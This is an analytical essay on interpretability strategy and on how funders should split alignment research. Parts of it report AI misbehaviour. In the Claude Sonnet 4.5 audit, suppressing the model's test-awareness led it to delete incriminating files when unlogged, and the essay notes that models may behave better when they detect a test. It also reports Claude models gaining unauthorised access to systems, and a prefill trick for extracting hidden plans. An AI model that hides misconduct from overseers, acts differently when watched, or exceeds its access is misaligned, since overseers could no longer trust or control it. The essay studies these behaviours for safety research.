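Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more freely, taking an interesting question and trying everything. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result but not much help in reaching one. A strict manager who allowed two weeks and one two-week extension might have ended Christina Lu's study of the Assistant before it found anything. Google DeepMind accepts that starting from a proxy task might have led that study nowhere, and calls Lindsey's team unusually successful at this kind of research. It credits the team's good judgement and its early access to new models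 that almost nobody has studied, where there is nearly always something to find. It expects that most researchers have neither advantage.

That explanation is reasonable, but it rests on the record of one team of five people. It also suggests that the right length for a time box depends on how much the subject has already been studied. A team looking at a new model's internals for the first time can probably explore without a fixed goal for longer than a team making the fiftieth study of an old, small model. The second team gains more from a stopping rule because its time would be more useful elsewhere.

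### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Google DeepMind's main example of the new approach is an audit by Lindsey's team. When the team partly suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Details in Anthropic's own account affect how much this result proves.

The main test consisted of 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong. In one, the model works for a company, learns that a scan is about to expose its misconduct, and has a chance to delete the files while nothing is being logged. In more than 80% of the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it seemed to be in a test. The team used a sparse autoencoder to compare the finished model with a version from partway through training. Several of the components that had become much more active on such scenarios related to fake or fictional material.

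The team then collected 14 patterns that might represent the model recognizing a test. Ten were autoencoder components. The other four were differences in activations between paired prompts, for instance the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus those for "The following is a real scenario". They suppressed one pattern at a time while the model worked through the scenarios.

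| Test | How often the model mentioned a test | Misaligned normally | Misaligned with a pattern suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the pattern |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The well-known 8% misbehaviour rate is the highest of 14 results, and picking the highest tends to exaggerate the effect. It also comes from eight cases in 100, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Every pattern made the model mention tests less often, but most produced misbehaviour in 5% of cases or fewer, and some produced none. However, suppressing ten autoencoder components chosen at random produced no misbehaviour, so the effect wasn't just the result of disturbing the model.

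Anthropic couldn't fully rule out two more mundane explanations. A pattern that represents "this is fictional" might also represent something about ethical behavior, in which case removing it would make the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. The steering may also have slightly damaged the model's reasoning. In one case the steered model deleted the files without discussing the decision, which models rarely do when they misbehave without steering.

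Even the highest rate was below the roughly 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4 on the same scenarios without any steering. On research sabotage, the older model misbehaved in over 40% of cases. Most likely, Claude Sonnet 4.5 really was better behaved than its predecessor, but it also looked better on the ordinary tests than it was. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside tester, also could not rule out that the low rate of deception it found came partly from the model recognising tests.

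The audit is weaker evidence for simple methods than it first appears. Nanda told the December audience that elaborate interpretability had contributed nothing and that subtracting a single pair of prompts had been enough. But the team had found several of the patterns with the help of an autoencoder. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in longer conversations, one autoencoder component and one prompt pair stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour. Anthropic also set the steering strength differently for the two kinds of pattern, so the comparison wasn't fair. It seems safer to conclude that the simple method did about as well with much less effort, which is still a good reason to try it first.

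The audit does seem to answer one long-standing complaint. In August, Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) that interpretability still lacked a clear success in safety. His example was a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. OpenAI found and fixed that problem without, as far as the public knows, looking inside the model. The audit Anthropic published the following month is close to what Potts had found missing.

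### Meeting the proxy and missing the goal

A proxy task measures something other than what the researchers care about, so they can improve at the task without getting closer to the goal. Researchers often call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now" in its reasoning.

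A single overall score can be badly misleading. Suppose a test contains 100 lies, of which the model plans 90 openly and hides 10. A detector that catches every open lie and no hidden ones scores 90%. If a more capable model hides 95 of its 100 lies, the same detector catches only 5%. Raising the original score from 50% to 90% would have been progress on the test but not on detecting hidden lies. If the researchers had reported the two kinds of lie separately, they would have seen from the start that the detector caught no hidden ones.

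The Anthropic audit came close to this kind of failure. It is easy to count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test, and a team that used this count as its proxy could have announced success with any of the 14 patterns. Where its behaviour stayed the same, the model quite possibly still recognised the tests and had only stopped mentioning them.

Participants can also succeed by using a method that may not be available in practice. In the hidden-goal experiment, the researchers had access to a set of training documents, including a small fraction of suspicious ones that had taught the model its goal. Some solutions therefore amounted to a clever search through the documents. With an actual misaligned model, there might be no such documents to find.

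A proxy can also stop working as models improve. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by writing the opening words of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. A commenter under Google DeepMind's post argued that this works because today's models don't recognize the trick, and that smarter ones will. The commenter suggested building models that do recognize it and testing methods on those. Nanda replied that such models are fine for testing one specific thing, but that a researcher who explores them freely may only learn about the quirks of an artificial model.

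*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a 2026 review that supports the new approach, identifies this drift as the approach's main risk. To counter it, Google DeepMind itself advises teams to keep looking for flaws in their proxies and to replace a proxy when it stops tracking the North Star. This is good advice, but following it means trying to discredit the number that makes your own project look successful. A funder could make this easier by paying someone outside the project to design a second test that the team doesn't see until the end.

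Insisting on a proxy also has a drawback, because some important problems may not have one yet. Google DeepMind would usually wait until models improve enough to provide one. Another commenter proposed an exception for researchers who can explain both why a proxy is hard to find and why the work is worth doing anyway. The reply was that this seemed reasonable but set a high bar. Theoretical work like the Alignment Research Center's would often need this exception.

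### The case for full understanding

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older ambition in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao wants to understand completely how neural networks work, and likens other approaches to changing a program's settings until it runs, with no idea when it will break again. A safeguard that works for unknown reasons may likewise fail without warning on the next model. Researchers who know why it works can judge whether it will still work on a very different system, or at least anticipate the failure. Gao also thinks full understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model is either well-meaning or pretending to be.

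Google DeepMind complained that ambitious work lacked useful feedback, but Gao replies that it has plenty. Researchers can test an explanation of a component by using it to predict when the component will be active, replacing the real values in the model with those predictions, and checking whether the model still works. They can also test a circuit, a set of parts thought to produce some behaviour, by changing everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. If the behaviour changes, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and gradually tighten them.

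The main evidence of progress comes from comparing the circuits found in two studies. In 2022 researchers explained how a small model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case Mary. Their circuit included more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. These heads had over 1,500 channels in total, 64 in each, and the circuit left out the network's other main type of layer. Gao's team at OpenAI later trained small models in which nearly all the connections are zero. The team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person could often understand the result in a day.

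This is a striking improvement, but Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair. The 2022 team explained an existing model, while Gao's team built new ones that were meant to be easy to explain. Random parts of the new models are also much harder to understand than the parts in the chosen circuits. The method can't scale to the largest models by itself. Gao next aims to build an understandable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018, and hopes it would show researchers how to handle GPT-2. This plan advances one model generation at a time and starts far behind the systems that people are worried about.

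The first commenter under Gao's post doubted that the goal is attainable at all. An AI system absorbs more detail from the world than any person could hold in mind. Requiring only that a person be able to answer any particular question about the model doesn't help much, because a certain answer requires knowing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. Even answers that are probably right are difficult to get, because when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't reveal what the disabled part was doing. The commenter also saw little difference between the ambitious approach and the pragmatic one if probable answers are enough.

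Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but argues that the possible payoff justifies the bet. The commenter still wanted the field to pursue most of this work because it seemed more likely than other approaches to apply to future systems. They disagreed more about how to describe the work than about what to fund. Nanda and Lindsey had both signed the list of open problems that Sharkey and colleagues published in September 2025, so researchers who check their progress in different ways can agree on what the field doesn't know.

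Gao's measures are better than the reconstruction scores of 2024 because they test whether an explanation is correct. But researchers can't use either to determine how much understanding is enough to catch a dangerous model. Google DeepMind would judge ambitious work, like all other work, by its results on practical tasks. That seems fair in the long run, but applying this standard today would probably end the work on small models before anyone found out whether it scales.

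### Breakthroughs without a theory of change

Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, brought up Newton and Darwin under Google DeepMind's post, and Rohin Shah, who leads alignment research at DeepMind, replied that nearly all progress is marginal. Later in the exchange, Ngo gave up the word "marginalist" because it had combined two complaints, one about work that mainly aims to persuade politicians and another about work that does try to make models safer, but through engineering. He wanted more science, by which he meant work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance whether a safeguard will succeed.

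Shah pointed out that most people would count much of this "engineering" as science. He thought that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of that beforehand. He also found Ngo's position odd because Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. If the outcome is in doubt, Shah argued, many modest improvements should shift the odds. Ngo answered that modest improvements can backfire, and that he trusted only interpretability and the theory of agency to do more good than harm. Shah replied that every part of the field, including the scientific parts, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, and that what matters is whether the expected effect is good.

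I think most readers would agree that Shah makes the stronger case in this exchange about engineering, but that doesn't settle whether a theory of change is a good way to filter scientific work.

Newton had no theory of change, but anyone could test his predictions against the movements of the planets. Nanda distinguishes between an objective task, which shows whether an insight is true, and a North Star, which is meant to ensure that it is also useful. Ngo's objection applies only to the demand for usefulness. Google DeepMind partly accepts this, saying that people who simply want to understand networks have less need of a North Star but should still check their insights against something objective.

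David Bau, who studies interpretability at Northeastern University, replied to Google DeepMind with a historical example in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). He recalls that Venetian glassmakers had a thriving trade in spectacles when Galileo built a telescope from their glass. The Venetian senate doubled Galileo's salary because the telescope could spot distant ships. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, a use unrelated to spotting ships, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this was hardly idle curiosity, since Galileo already cared about whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the text.

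Galileo's discovery of Jupiter's moons would have passed Google DeepMind's test of truth but failed its test of usefulness. He worked out within about a week that the specks near Jupiter were moving around it, and other astronomers could check. But he would have had no good answer if asked what practical task the discovery helped with. A funder who wants to leave room for such discoveries could keep the time box and the test of truth, and drop the test of usefulness for a limited number of projects. Members of Google DeepMind's team disagree about how many such projects there should be. The team accepts that the biggest insights may come disproportionately from undirected work, but it suspects that researchers already do too much of it.

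### What both camps produced in 2026

The pragmatic approach has had more influence on how developers check their models. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic examined the model's internals before releasing it in April 2026. But the problem that made the 2025 audit famous remains. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Steering let auditors see past this behaviour in one model, but developers still have no reliable way to prevent it.

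In May 2026 Anthropic also introduced natural language autoencoders, which train Claude to translate its activations into ordinary text. The text is far easier to read than a list of components, but Anthropic warned that it may describe things that the activations don't contain, and that nobody can tell which part of the activations led to a given statement. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post by Yogesh from the same month, argues that because of these problems the method fails both as a way to understand models and as a safety tool. Yogesh sees it as typical of pragmatic interpretability, which requires extra work on a model's internals and then has to compete with easier methods that ignore them. Yogesh expects projects that have to produce both understanding and a better score to put the score first.

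The warning about scores is sound, but the verdict on the method is too harsh. An unreliable translator can still suggest where to look, as sparse autoencoders do, if somebody checks each suggestion another way. It would be dangerous mainly if people used it as a monitor and believed its reports without checking them.

The ambitious camp's results in 2026 concerned much smaller or simpler systems. The Alignment Research Center's new estimates, which beat sampling, apply only to untrained networks. *AlgZoo*, a January post that links to Gao's, presents a collection of models that have yet to be explained, though they have fewer than 1,500 parameters and the largest models have many billions. In February the company Goodfire set out a plan to break models into meaningful parts, predict what each piece of training data would teach them, and change what they would learn before they learn it.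 That would be extremely useful for alignment, but Goodfire describes it as a long-term aim.

These results don't show which approach is better, because the two camps worked on different problems. The hidden-goal experiment could compare them directly. An outside group would train a model with a secret goal, give both camps the same time and computing power, and withhold the training documents. It would then repeat the contest with a model trained to hide its goal from probes and steering. If Gao is right about why understanding matters, the ambitious methods should lose the first round and do better in the second. For now, the second round would need a very small model, because the ambitious methods don't yet work on large ones.

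## Spreading effort over several approaches

A funder who can't tell whether the ambitious or the pragmatic camp is right about interpretability can pay for both. Resolution and Anthropic each call their mix of research a portfolio, a word borrowed from investors who buy shares in many companies to avoid depending on one. The case for spreading research effort this way rests on assumptions that don't always hold.

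### What the argument assumes

Spreading effort over several approaches makes sense only if returns to each approach diminish, as they usually do when funders pay for the best projects first. If every extra million did as much good as the last, a funder should give everything to the best approach.

Spreading effort also makes sense only if the outcome is uncertain. A funder who knew which approach would work would fund only that one. Knowing the odds doesn't remove the uncertainty, because an approach with a 40% chance of success may fail while one with a 20% chance succeeds.

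Finally, spreading effort offers little protection if the approaches would all fail for the same reason. Two research programmes with different names and staff may still depend on the same mistaken assumption.

When these conditions hold, the funder should follow the rule of equal marginal returns, which means moving money between approaches until the last unit adds the same benefit in each. But benefits don't simply add up when what matters is that at least one approach works. If two approaches succeed independently with chances *p*₁ and *p*₂, both fail with probability (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), so the chance that at least one works is

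1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

With chances of 40% and 20%, this comes to 52%. Adding them would give 60%, which counts the cases where both work twice.

### Ten units and two lines of research

Suppose a funder has ten units of money to divide between a goal-directed line and an exploratory one. If a line receives *x* units, its chance of success is

- goal-directed: 0.4(1 − e^(−*x*/3))
- exploratory: 0.2(1 − e^(−*x*/3))

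The 0.4 and 0.2 are the highest chances of success the two lines can reach, however much money they get. The part in brackets rises quickly and then levels off, reaching 63% after three units and 96% after ten. With equal funding, the goal-directed line is always twice as likely to work.

Putting all ten units of effort into the goal-directed line gives a 39% chance of success. But the tenth unit adds only 0.6 percentage points, and it would add 3.5 as the first unit of the exploratory line. If the two lines are independent, the best split is about 6.5 units on the goal-directed line and 3.5 on the exploratory line, which raises the chance of success to 44%.

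This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two lines are independent. The ceiling can be read as the chance that a line can work at all, and the part in brackets as the chance that researchers then succeed. If the exploratory line could work only where the goal-directed line could also work, perhaps because both require that people can make sense of a model's activations, exploration should get nothing. This is because a unit does equal good in either line where both could work, but a unit of exploration achieves nothing where only the goal-directed line could work. If instead each line could work only where the other could not, exploration should get about 4 units, and the chance of success is 49%.

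| Goal-directed : exploratory | Exploratory could work only where goal-directed could | Independent | Each could work only where the other could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 : 0 | 38.6% | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| 6.5 : 3.5 | 37.0% | 44.3% | 49.2% |
| 6 : 4 | 36.6% | 44.2% | 49.3% |
| 5 : 5 | 35.5% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Each line of research has the same odds throughout the table, so the columns differ only because of correlation, which matters as much as the individual odds. An independent exploratory line is worth some funding as long as its ceiling is above about 2%. A line with one chance in thirty can therefore be worth funding when a line with one chance in five is not.

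If the approaches are independent, dividing the money equally does less than one percentage point worse than the best split. A funder would do better to find out whether two approaches share an assumption than to agonise over giving one of them 60% or 65% of the money.

If the budget is less than about three units in total, the funder should put everything on the goal-directed line, even if the lines are independent, because returns there will not have fallen to the level of the other line's.

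### Do alignment methods fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to answer this for actual methods. They considered defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. But if they all fail under the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, just as often as a single safeguard would.

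Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Five of these conditions could defeat RLHF and two related methods, reinforcement learning from AI feedback and the weak-supervisor method that OpenAI's Superalignment team tested. All three could fail if capabilities jump suddenly, models learn early to fake good behaviour, emergent misalignment occurs, judging work is no easier than doing it, or good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. A laboratory that relied on all three would therefore have much less protection than three methods with unrelated weaknesses would provide.

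Debate and activation steering make a better pair, since they share only the last of these weaknesses. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model, or that the two methods work well together. Dung and Mai recommend often favouring a method that fails in unusual ways over a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

That advice follows from the arithmetic, but the comparison behind it rests on judgements, not an experiment, and some of the judgements are inconsistent. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into pieces for weaker AI systems. Dung and Mai mark this approach as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. The table also gives every condition the same weight, though emergent misalignment is probably less serious than early, well-hidden deception, since OpenAI's researchers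 could largely reverse it with brief retraining.

Nobody knew about emergent misalignment, one of the seven conditions, until Betley asked a model an idle question. So exploratory work can contribute to a portfolio by revealing that several existing safeguards share a weakness, even if it doesn't supply a safeguard itself.

Researchers using different methods can still make the same mistakes. A reader of Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) pointed out that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one AI model did most of the research, they might all make the same subtle mistake, with no independent group to catch it.

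### Why research is not like shares

An investor who owns two shares receives the return on both, but when there are rival solutions to one problem, society benefits mostly from the best one, since a second discovery of the same thing adds little. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) built their analysis in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* on this difference, modeling the benefit to society from two projects with results *x*₁ and *x*₂ as the larger of the two.

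This makes risk more valuable. In one of their examples, a project's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5, and a rival can choose either the same range or a wider one from 3 to 6, which has the same average of 4.5. The better of the two results averages 4.67 if both projects use the narrow range and 4.89 if the rival uses the wide one. A bad result does society little harm because the other project's result can be used instead. A research funder with a good fallback should therefore want the wider spread, even though an investor would normally treat it as a drawback.

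Investors can use years of price data to estimate how shares move together, and their purchases barely affect how the companies perform. Research funders have no such record, and they make grants specifically to change a project's prospects.

Approaches to alignment sometimes complement each other rather than compete. Anthropic wants both better ways to make systems safe and better ways to tell how safe they are, and a developer may well need both. Suppose the two lines in the example above were independent and both had to work. The best split would then be 5 to 5, and the chance of success would be only about 5%. The funder would still spread its money, but now because each line is useless without the other.

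### A few projects with most of the value

A few projects also supply most of the value of research. Suppose every project in a safe line is worth 2 units, while in a risky line 3% of projects are worth 100 and the rest nothing. The risky line is better on average, at 3 units per project, but a funder who backs ten risky projects has a 74% chance of getting nothing. With a hundred projects, that chance is still about 5%.

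A funder who compared the two lines after ten projects would therefore usually choose the wrong one. This is a good reason to fund many risky projects and judge them as a group, but it isn't in itself a reason to put some money in the safe line, which has the lower average. An investor saving for retirement might want that safety, but a philanthropic funder cares about how much the whole field achieves and can accept a poor record of its own.

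Skewed payoffs also make bad research easy to defend. If the true success rate of the risky projects is 1%, each is worth only 1 unit on average, half as much as a safe one. A hundred projects would produce about one success at that rate and about three at the higher rate, and luck could easily hide the difference. In alignment, the payoff is at least limited, because no project can remove more risk than exists.

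According to Mandler (2011), scientists who always choose the project with the highest expected value may keep making slight variations on existing work, because they ignore the later projects that a new line of research might make possible. A funder who valued only Betley's original experiment on emergent misalignment, and not the follow-ups at other laboratories, would have missed most of the benefit.

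### Easy, intermediate and hard alignment

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said it did not know how hard alignment would turn out to be, so it planned a portfolio of research that would be useful in three scenarios.

| Scenario | What is true | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods such as RLHF are already largely sufficient | Speed up the benefits and work on misuse and social disruption |
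| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but enough research can prevent it | Find and spread safe ways to train powerful models |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control systems much more capable than people | Collect the evidence and sound the alarm |

Anthropic concentrates on the intermediate scenario because research can change the outcome most there. This reasoning holds even if that scenario isn't the most likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. A training method that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points in the intermediate scenario, and does nothing in the others, lowers the overall risk by 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 points. A warning that cuts the risk by 5 points only in the pessimistic scenario lowers the overall risk by 0.5 points. If the pessimistic scenario had a 20% chance and the optimistic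 one 50%, the warning would lower the overall risk by 1 point, which is more than the training method would.

The best mix thus depends on the probabilities, and Anthropic published none. Hubinger (2025) gave his own estimates in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. In early 2024 he had put the chance of catastrophic trouble at 5–10% from pretraining alone, 10–15% from reinforcement learning that brings out a bad character, and 20–25% from reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world. By late 2025 he had lowered the first figure to 1–5%. He still worried most about the third risk, which he thought developers had hardly encountered because they had done little of that kind of training. These estimates are rough, but a funder can use them to decide what to study next.

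The scenarios overlap, which weakens the argument. Anthropic thought that improving existing methods might be enough in a "medium-easy" world, while interpretability might be the best bet in a "medium-hard" one. But if interpretability would also work in the easier world, the situation resembles the case in the numerical example where one line of research should get no effort. The easier method should then get a share only if it is quicker or cheaper. In that example, an exploratory line that produced results three times as fast should get about 0.7 of a unit instead of zero.

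Unlike investments in a portfolio, Anthropic's research plans can also conflict with each other. The company argues that it needs to build leading models to study their safety, and admits that this could speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. That may be an acceptable risk in the intermediate scenario, but in the pessimistic one, building such models is the main thing to avoid.

Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist, so it is hard to tell which scenario is the real one. Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that simple changes to training had nearly eliminated some kinds of misbehaviour, but that aligning models too capable for people to check was still an unsolved problem. Hubinger likewise thinks the successes so far are mainly evidence about the easy version of the problem.

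The optimistic scenario has since become harder to defend. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents suggest that existing methods are not yet sufficient, though they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the testers had deliberately switched off some safeguards.

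Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now describes something close to the intermediate scenario. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that one or two extra years of alignment work before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. This matches the plan for the pessimistic scenario, but without a stated threshold, outsiders can't judge how much evidence Anthropic would need before stopping. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the related criticism that the company looks good if its methods can solve the problems, but things look grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond those methods.

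### How scientists divide themselves

Even if a funder knew the best split, researchers would still choose much of their own work. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that X-ray pictures are more likely to reveal it than guesswork with models, so each sensibly chooses X-rays. As a group, they would do better if some tried the models.

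The numerical example uses Kitcher's simplest formula for the chance of success, and he assumes that at most one of the methods can work. With ten units and the same rate of diminishing returns, the better method would need to be about 28 times as promising as the other to justify putting all the effort into it. Kitcher's historical case is continental drift, which most geologists in the 1920s and 1930s had apparently strong physical reasons to reject. The field was lucky that Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the idea.

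He also considers research that achieves little until enough people work on it, in which case the advice can reverse. If each line in the example needed all ten units to reach its full potential, putting everything on the goal-directed line would give a 40% chance of success, while a split of 6.5 to 3.5 would give only 34%. If each line needed just four units, the funder could fully fund both and reach 60%. A funder who spreads money over teams that are all too small gets the benefits of neither concentrating nor diversifying.

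Competition for credit helps spread researchers across different approaches. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, report that Kitcher and Michael Strevens both found conditions under which self-interested scientists divide themselves in the best way. Dasgupta and Maskin, however, concluded that competitors choose projects that are too similar. A researcher who tries something unusual makes it more likely that someone succeeds when the others fail, but receives no reward for that benefit to society.

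In the example, the desire for credit spreads researchers across the two lines, but not far enough. Ten researchers each contribute one unit of effort, only one line can work, and everyone on the successful line shares the credit equally. Nobody gains by switching once eight are on the goal-directed line and two on the exploratory one. The chance of success is then 47%, compared with 39% if everyone works on one line and 49% with a 6 to 4 split.

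Weisberg and Muldoon thought that Kitcher's approach suited races toward a single goal, such as finding the structure of DNA, but that most science is different. In their computer model, scientists move over a landscape where each location is a way of studying a topic and its height represents the importance of the findings there. Followers prefer locations that others have already visited, while mavericks avoid them. Groups made up only of followers did worse than scientists who ignored one another, and groups of mavericks did far better than either. Adding a few mavericks also made followers more productive, so Weisberg and Muldoon recommended mixed groups for many fields.

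Weisberg and Muldoon's model is the closest of these to exploratory work, but its main result is fragile. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson argue in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* that seeking novelty is not necessarily the best strategy and that Weisberg and Muldoon's case for dividing labour rests on errors. In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) argues that the finding that everyone should explore results from implausible assumptions. Her own model shows a benefit from combining explorers with people who develop what the explorers find, though not under all conditions.

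Kevin Zollman modeled how much scientists should share with one another. In his model, researchers try one of two methods, share their results with their contacts and switch to whichever method looks better. If everyone sees every result, an unlucky run of them can lead the whole group to drop the better method for good. Groups whose members have fewer contacts learn more slowly but settle on the better method more often. *Diversity and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2013) discusses this model alongside Kitcher's. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that the benefit of having fewer contacts appears mainly when the problem is hard, for instance because the methods differ little and data are scarce.

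Alignment probably fits that description, since clear results are rare. But Zollman's work is not a good argument for secrecy. In Polanyi's jigsaw analogy, scientists need to see one another's pieces, and a group that hides its results can repeat work that has already failed elsewhere. A funder can get much of the same protection by letting everyone publish and still supporting a few capable teams after the field has lost interest in their approach.

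An alignment funder cannot use any of these models to determine what percentage to spend on exploration, because small changes in the assumptions alter the answer. The models are more useful for exposing the common mistake of asking only which approach is best and then expecting everyone to work on it.

### Should a small funder fill gaps?

A small funder might object that it does not need a portfolio of its own. If the field as a whole should be diversified, the funder can look at what everyone else supports and pay for what is missing.

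The example supports this objection. Suppose other funders spend nine units on the goal-directed line and nothing on the independent exploratory line, and a new funder has one unit to spend. Spending it all on exploration raises the chance of success by 3.5 percentage points. Splitting it equally between the two raises the chance by 2.2 points, and spending it all on the goal-directed line raises it by 0.6. A funder who split the money to balance its own grants would therefore lose more than a third of the possible benefit.

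But a gap can exist for good reasons. If the neglected line could work only where the popular one could, filling the gap would add 0.3 points, about half as much as adding to the popular line. A gap also makes sense if both lines need ten units to reach their full potential and only one of them can work, since a single unit achieves almost nothing. Before filling a gap, a small funder should find out why others have left it, and whether anyone would help pay for the work if it started well.

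Other funders may also react. Suppose six funders, with one unit each, see four units on the goal-directed line and none on exploration. Each correctly calculates that its own unit would do more good in exploration. If all six act at once, the split becomes four units on the goal-directed line and six on exploration, and the chance of success is 42%, below the 44% they could have reached. They could avoid most of this loss by announcing grants early and deciding in turn. Merging into one large funder would also prevent the problem, but it could make the research less varied. *The road not taken* models competing companies and finds that mergers reduce both duplication and the variety of projects.

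When the field is close to balanced, looking for gaps stops being useful. If others spend six units on the goal-directed line and three on exploration, one more unit on either brings the chance of success to about 44%. The small funder should then support the work it is best able to judge. For example, a funder that is good at spotting mathematical talent may find a strong theorist whom others have overlooked, even in a popular line of research.

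Coefficient Giving can't rely on gap-filling in the same way. A grant as large as the one to Resolution can change the balance of the field, and other funders may plan around it. Coefficient Giving therefore has to consider the field's entire portfolio, including the work that would end if it stopped paying.

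## Funding in stages and the value of being able to stop

A funder can build its portfolio in stages by starting several lines of research cheaply, dropping the ones that go badly and spending the savings elsewhere. Supporters of exploratory work often argue that it suits this approach because a few months of open-ended research cost little and might reveal something important. Whether they are right depends on how much the first months reveal and whether anyone acts on it.

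### A line of research in two stages

Option value is the extra value a project has because the funder can stop or expand it after learning more. It equals the project's expected value if the funder makes the best decision at each stage with what it knows by then, minus the expected value of the best plan fixed at the start. That fixed plan may be to do nothing.

Suppose a line of research has a 10% chance of being promising. A promising line pays 100 half the time, and a hopeless one pays nothing. Stage one costs 1, stage two costs 4, and any payoff comes only after both. A funder who commits to both stages spends 5 and gets back 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 on average, so the project is worth no more than never starting.

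Now suppose stage one reveals whether the line is promising, and the funder stops if it isn't. It always spends 1, and one time in ten it spends another 4 to get an average of 50:

−1 + 0.1 × (50 − 4) = 3.6

The option value is therefore 3.6 units, all from not spending the 4 units of stage two in the 90% of cases where the line is hopeless.

In this example, the freedom to stop is worth most when the chance of promise is 10%. If the chance were 50%, the project would be worth 22, but committing to both stages would already be worth 20, so the freedom to stop would add only 2. If the chance were below about 2%, even stage one would not be worth funding. The freedom to stop is most valuable when the funder is undecided about committing to both stages, so it is not necessarily worth more for a more speculative idea.

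### When a short time box does harm

Stage one rarely gives such a clear answer. The value of the project falls as its results become less reliable:

| What stage one shows | Value of the project |
|---|---|
| It always separates promising lines from hopeless ones | 3.6 |
| 30% of hopeless lines also look promising | 2.5 |
| In addition, half the promising lines show nothing in time | 0.2 |
| In addition, three quarters of the promising lines show nothing in time | −0.9 |

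Following up a hopeless line of research wastes 4, while dropping a promising one loses 46. A funder could therefore follow up eleven hopeless lines and still lose less than it would by dropping one promising one.

A time box is meant to keep the funder from spending too much on unpromising lines of research, but if it is too short, it leads to the more expensive mistake of dropping promising ones. If half the promising lines show nothing in time, a line that has shown nothing still has about a 7% chance of being promising. Continuing it would bring in 3.7 on average and cost 4, so the funder is right to stop. But by stopping every such line, the funder loses half the promising ones.

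A longer first stage can be well worth the cost. Suppose doubling its length raises its cost to 2 but reveals 90% of the promising lines. Even if just as many hopeless lines look promising, the value rises from 0.2 to 1.1.

The right length for a time box therefore depends on how soon good work in a field usually shows promise. Google DeepMind's two-week target suits quick experiments, but Christina Lu's study of the Assistant needed longer. A funder could check when each of its successful projects first showed promise. If half of them took longer than its current time box, the funder is in the third row of the table.

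### Weitzman's rule for what to try first

A funder that pays in stages must also decide which line of research to start with. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a simple version of this problem. In his model, a searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. She must pay, and sometimes wait, to open a box. She can stop at any time, but she keeps only the best reward she has found. Heckman (2021), in *Gittins Index Excerpt*, applies the same model to people choosing among occupations or college majors.

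The inputs for each box are its cost *c*, the delay before its contents are known, and the probabilities of the possible rewards *x*. The output is a single number, the reservation price *z*. This is the sure reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it now and opening the box with that reward to fall back on:

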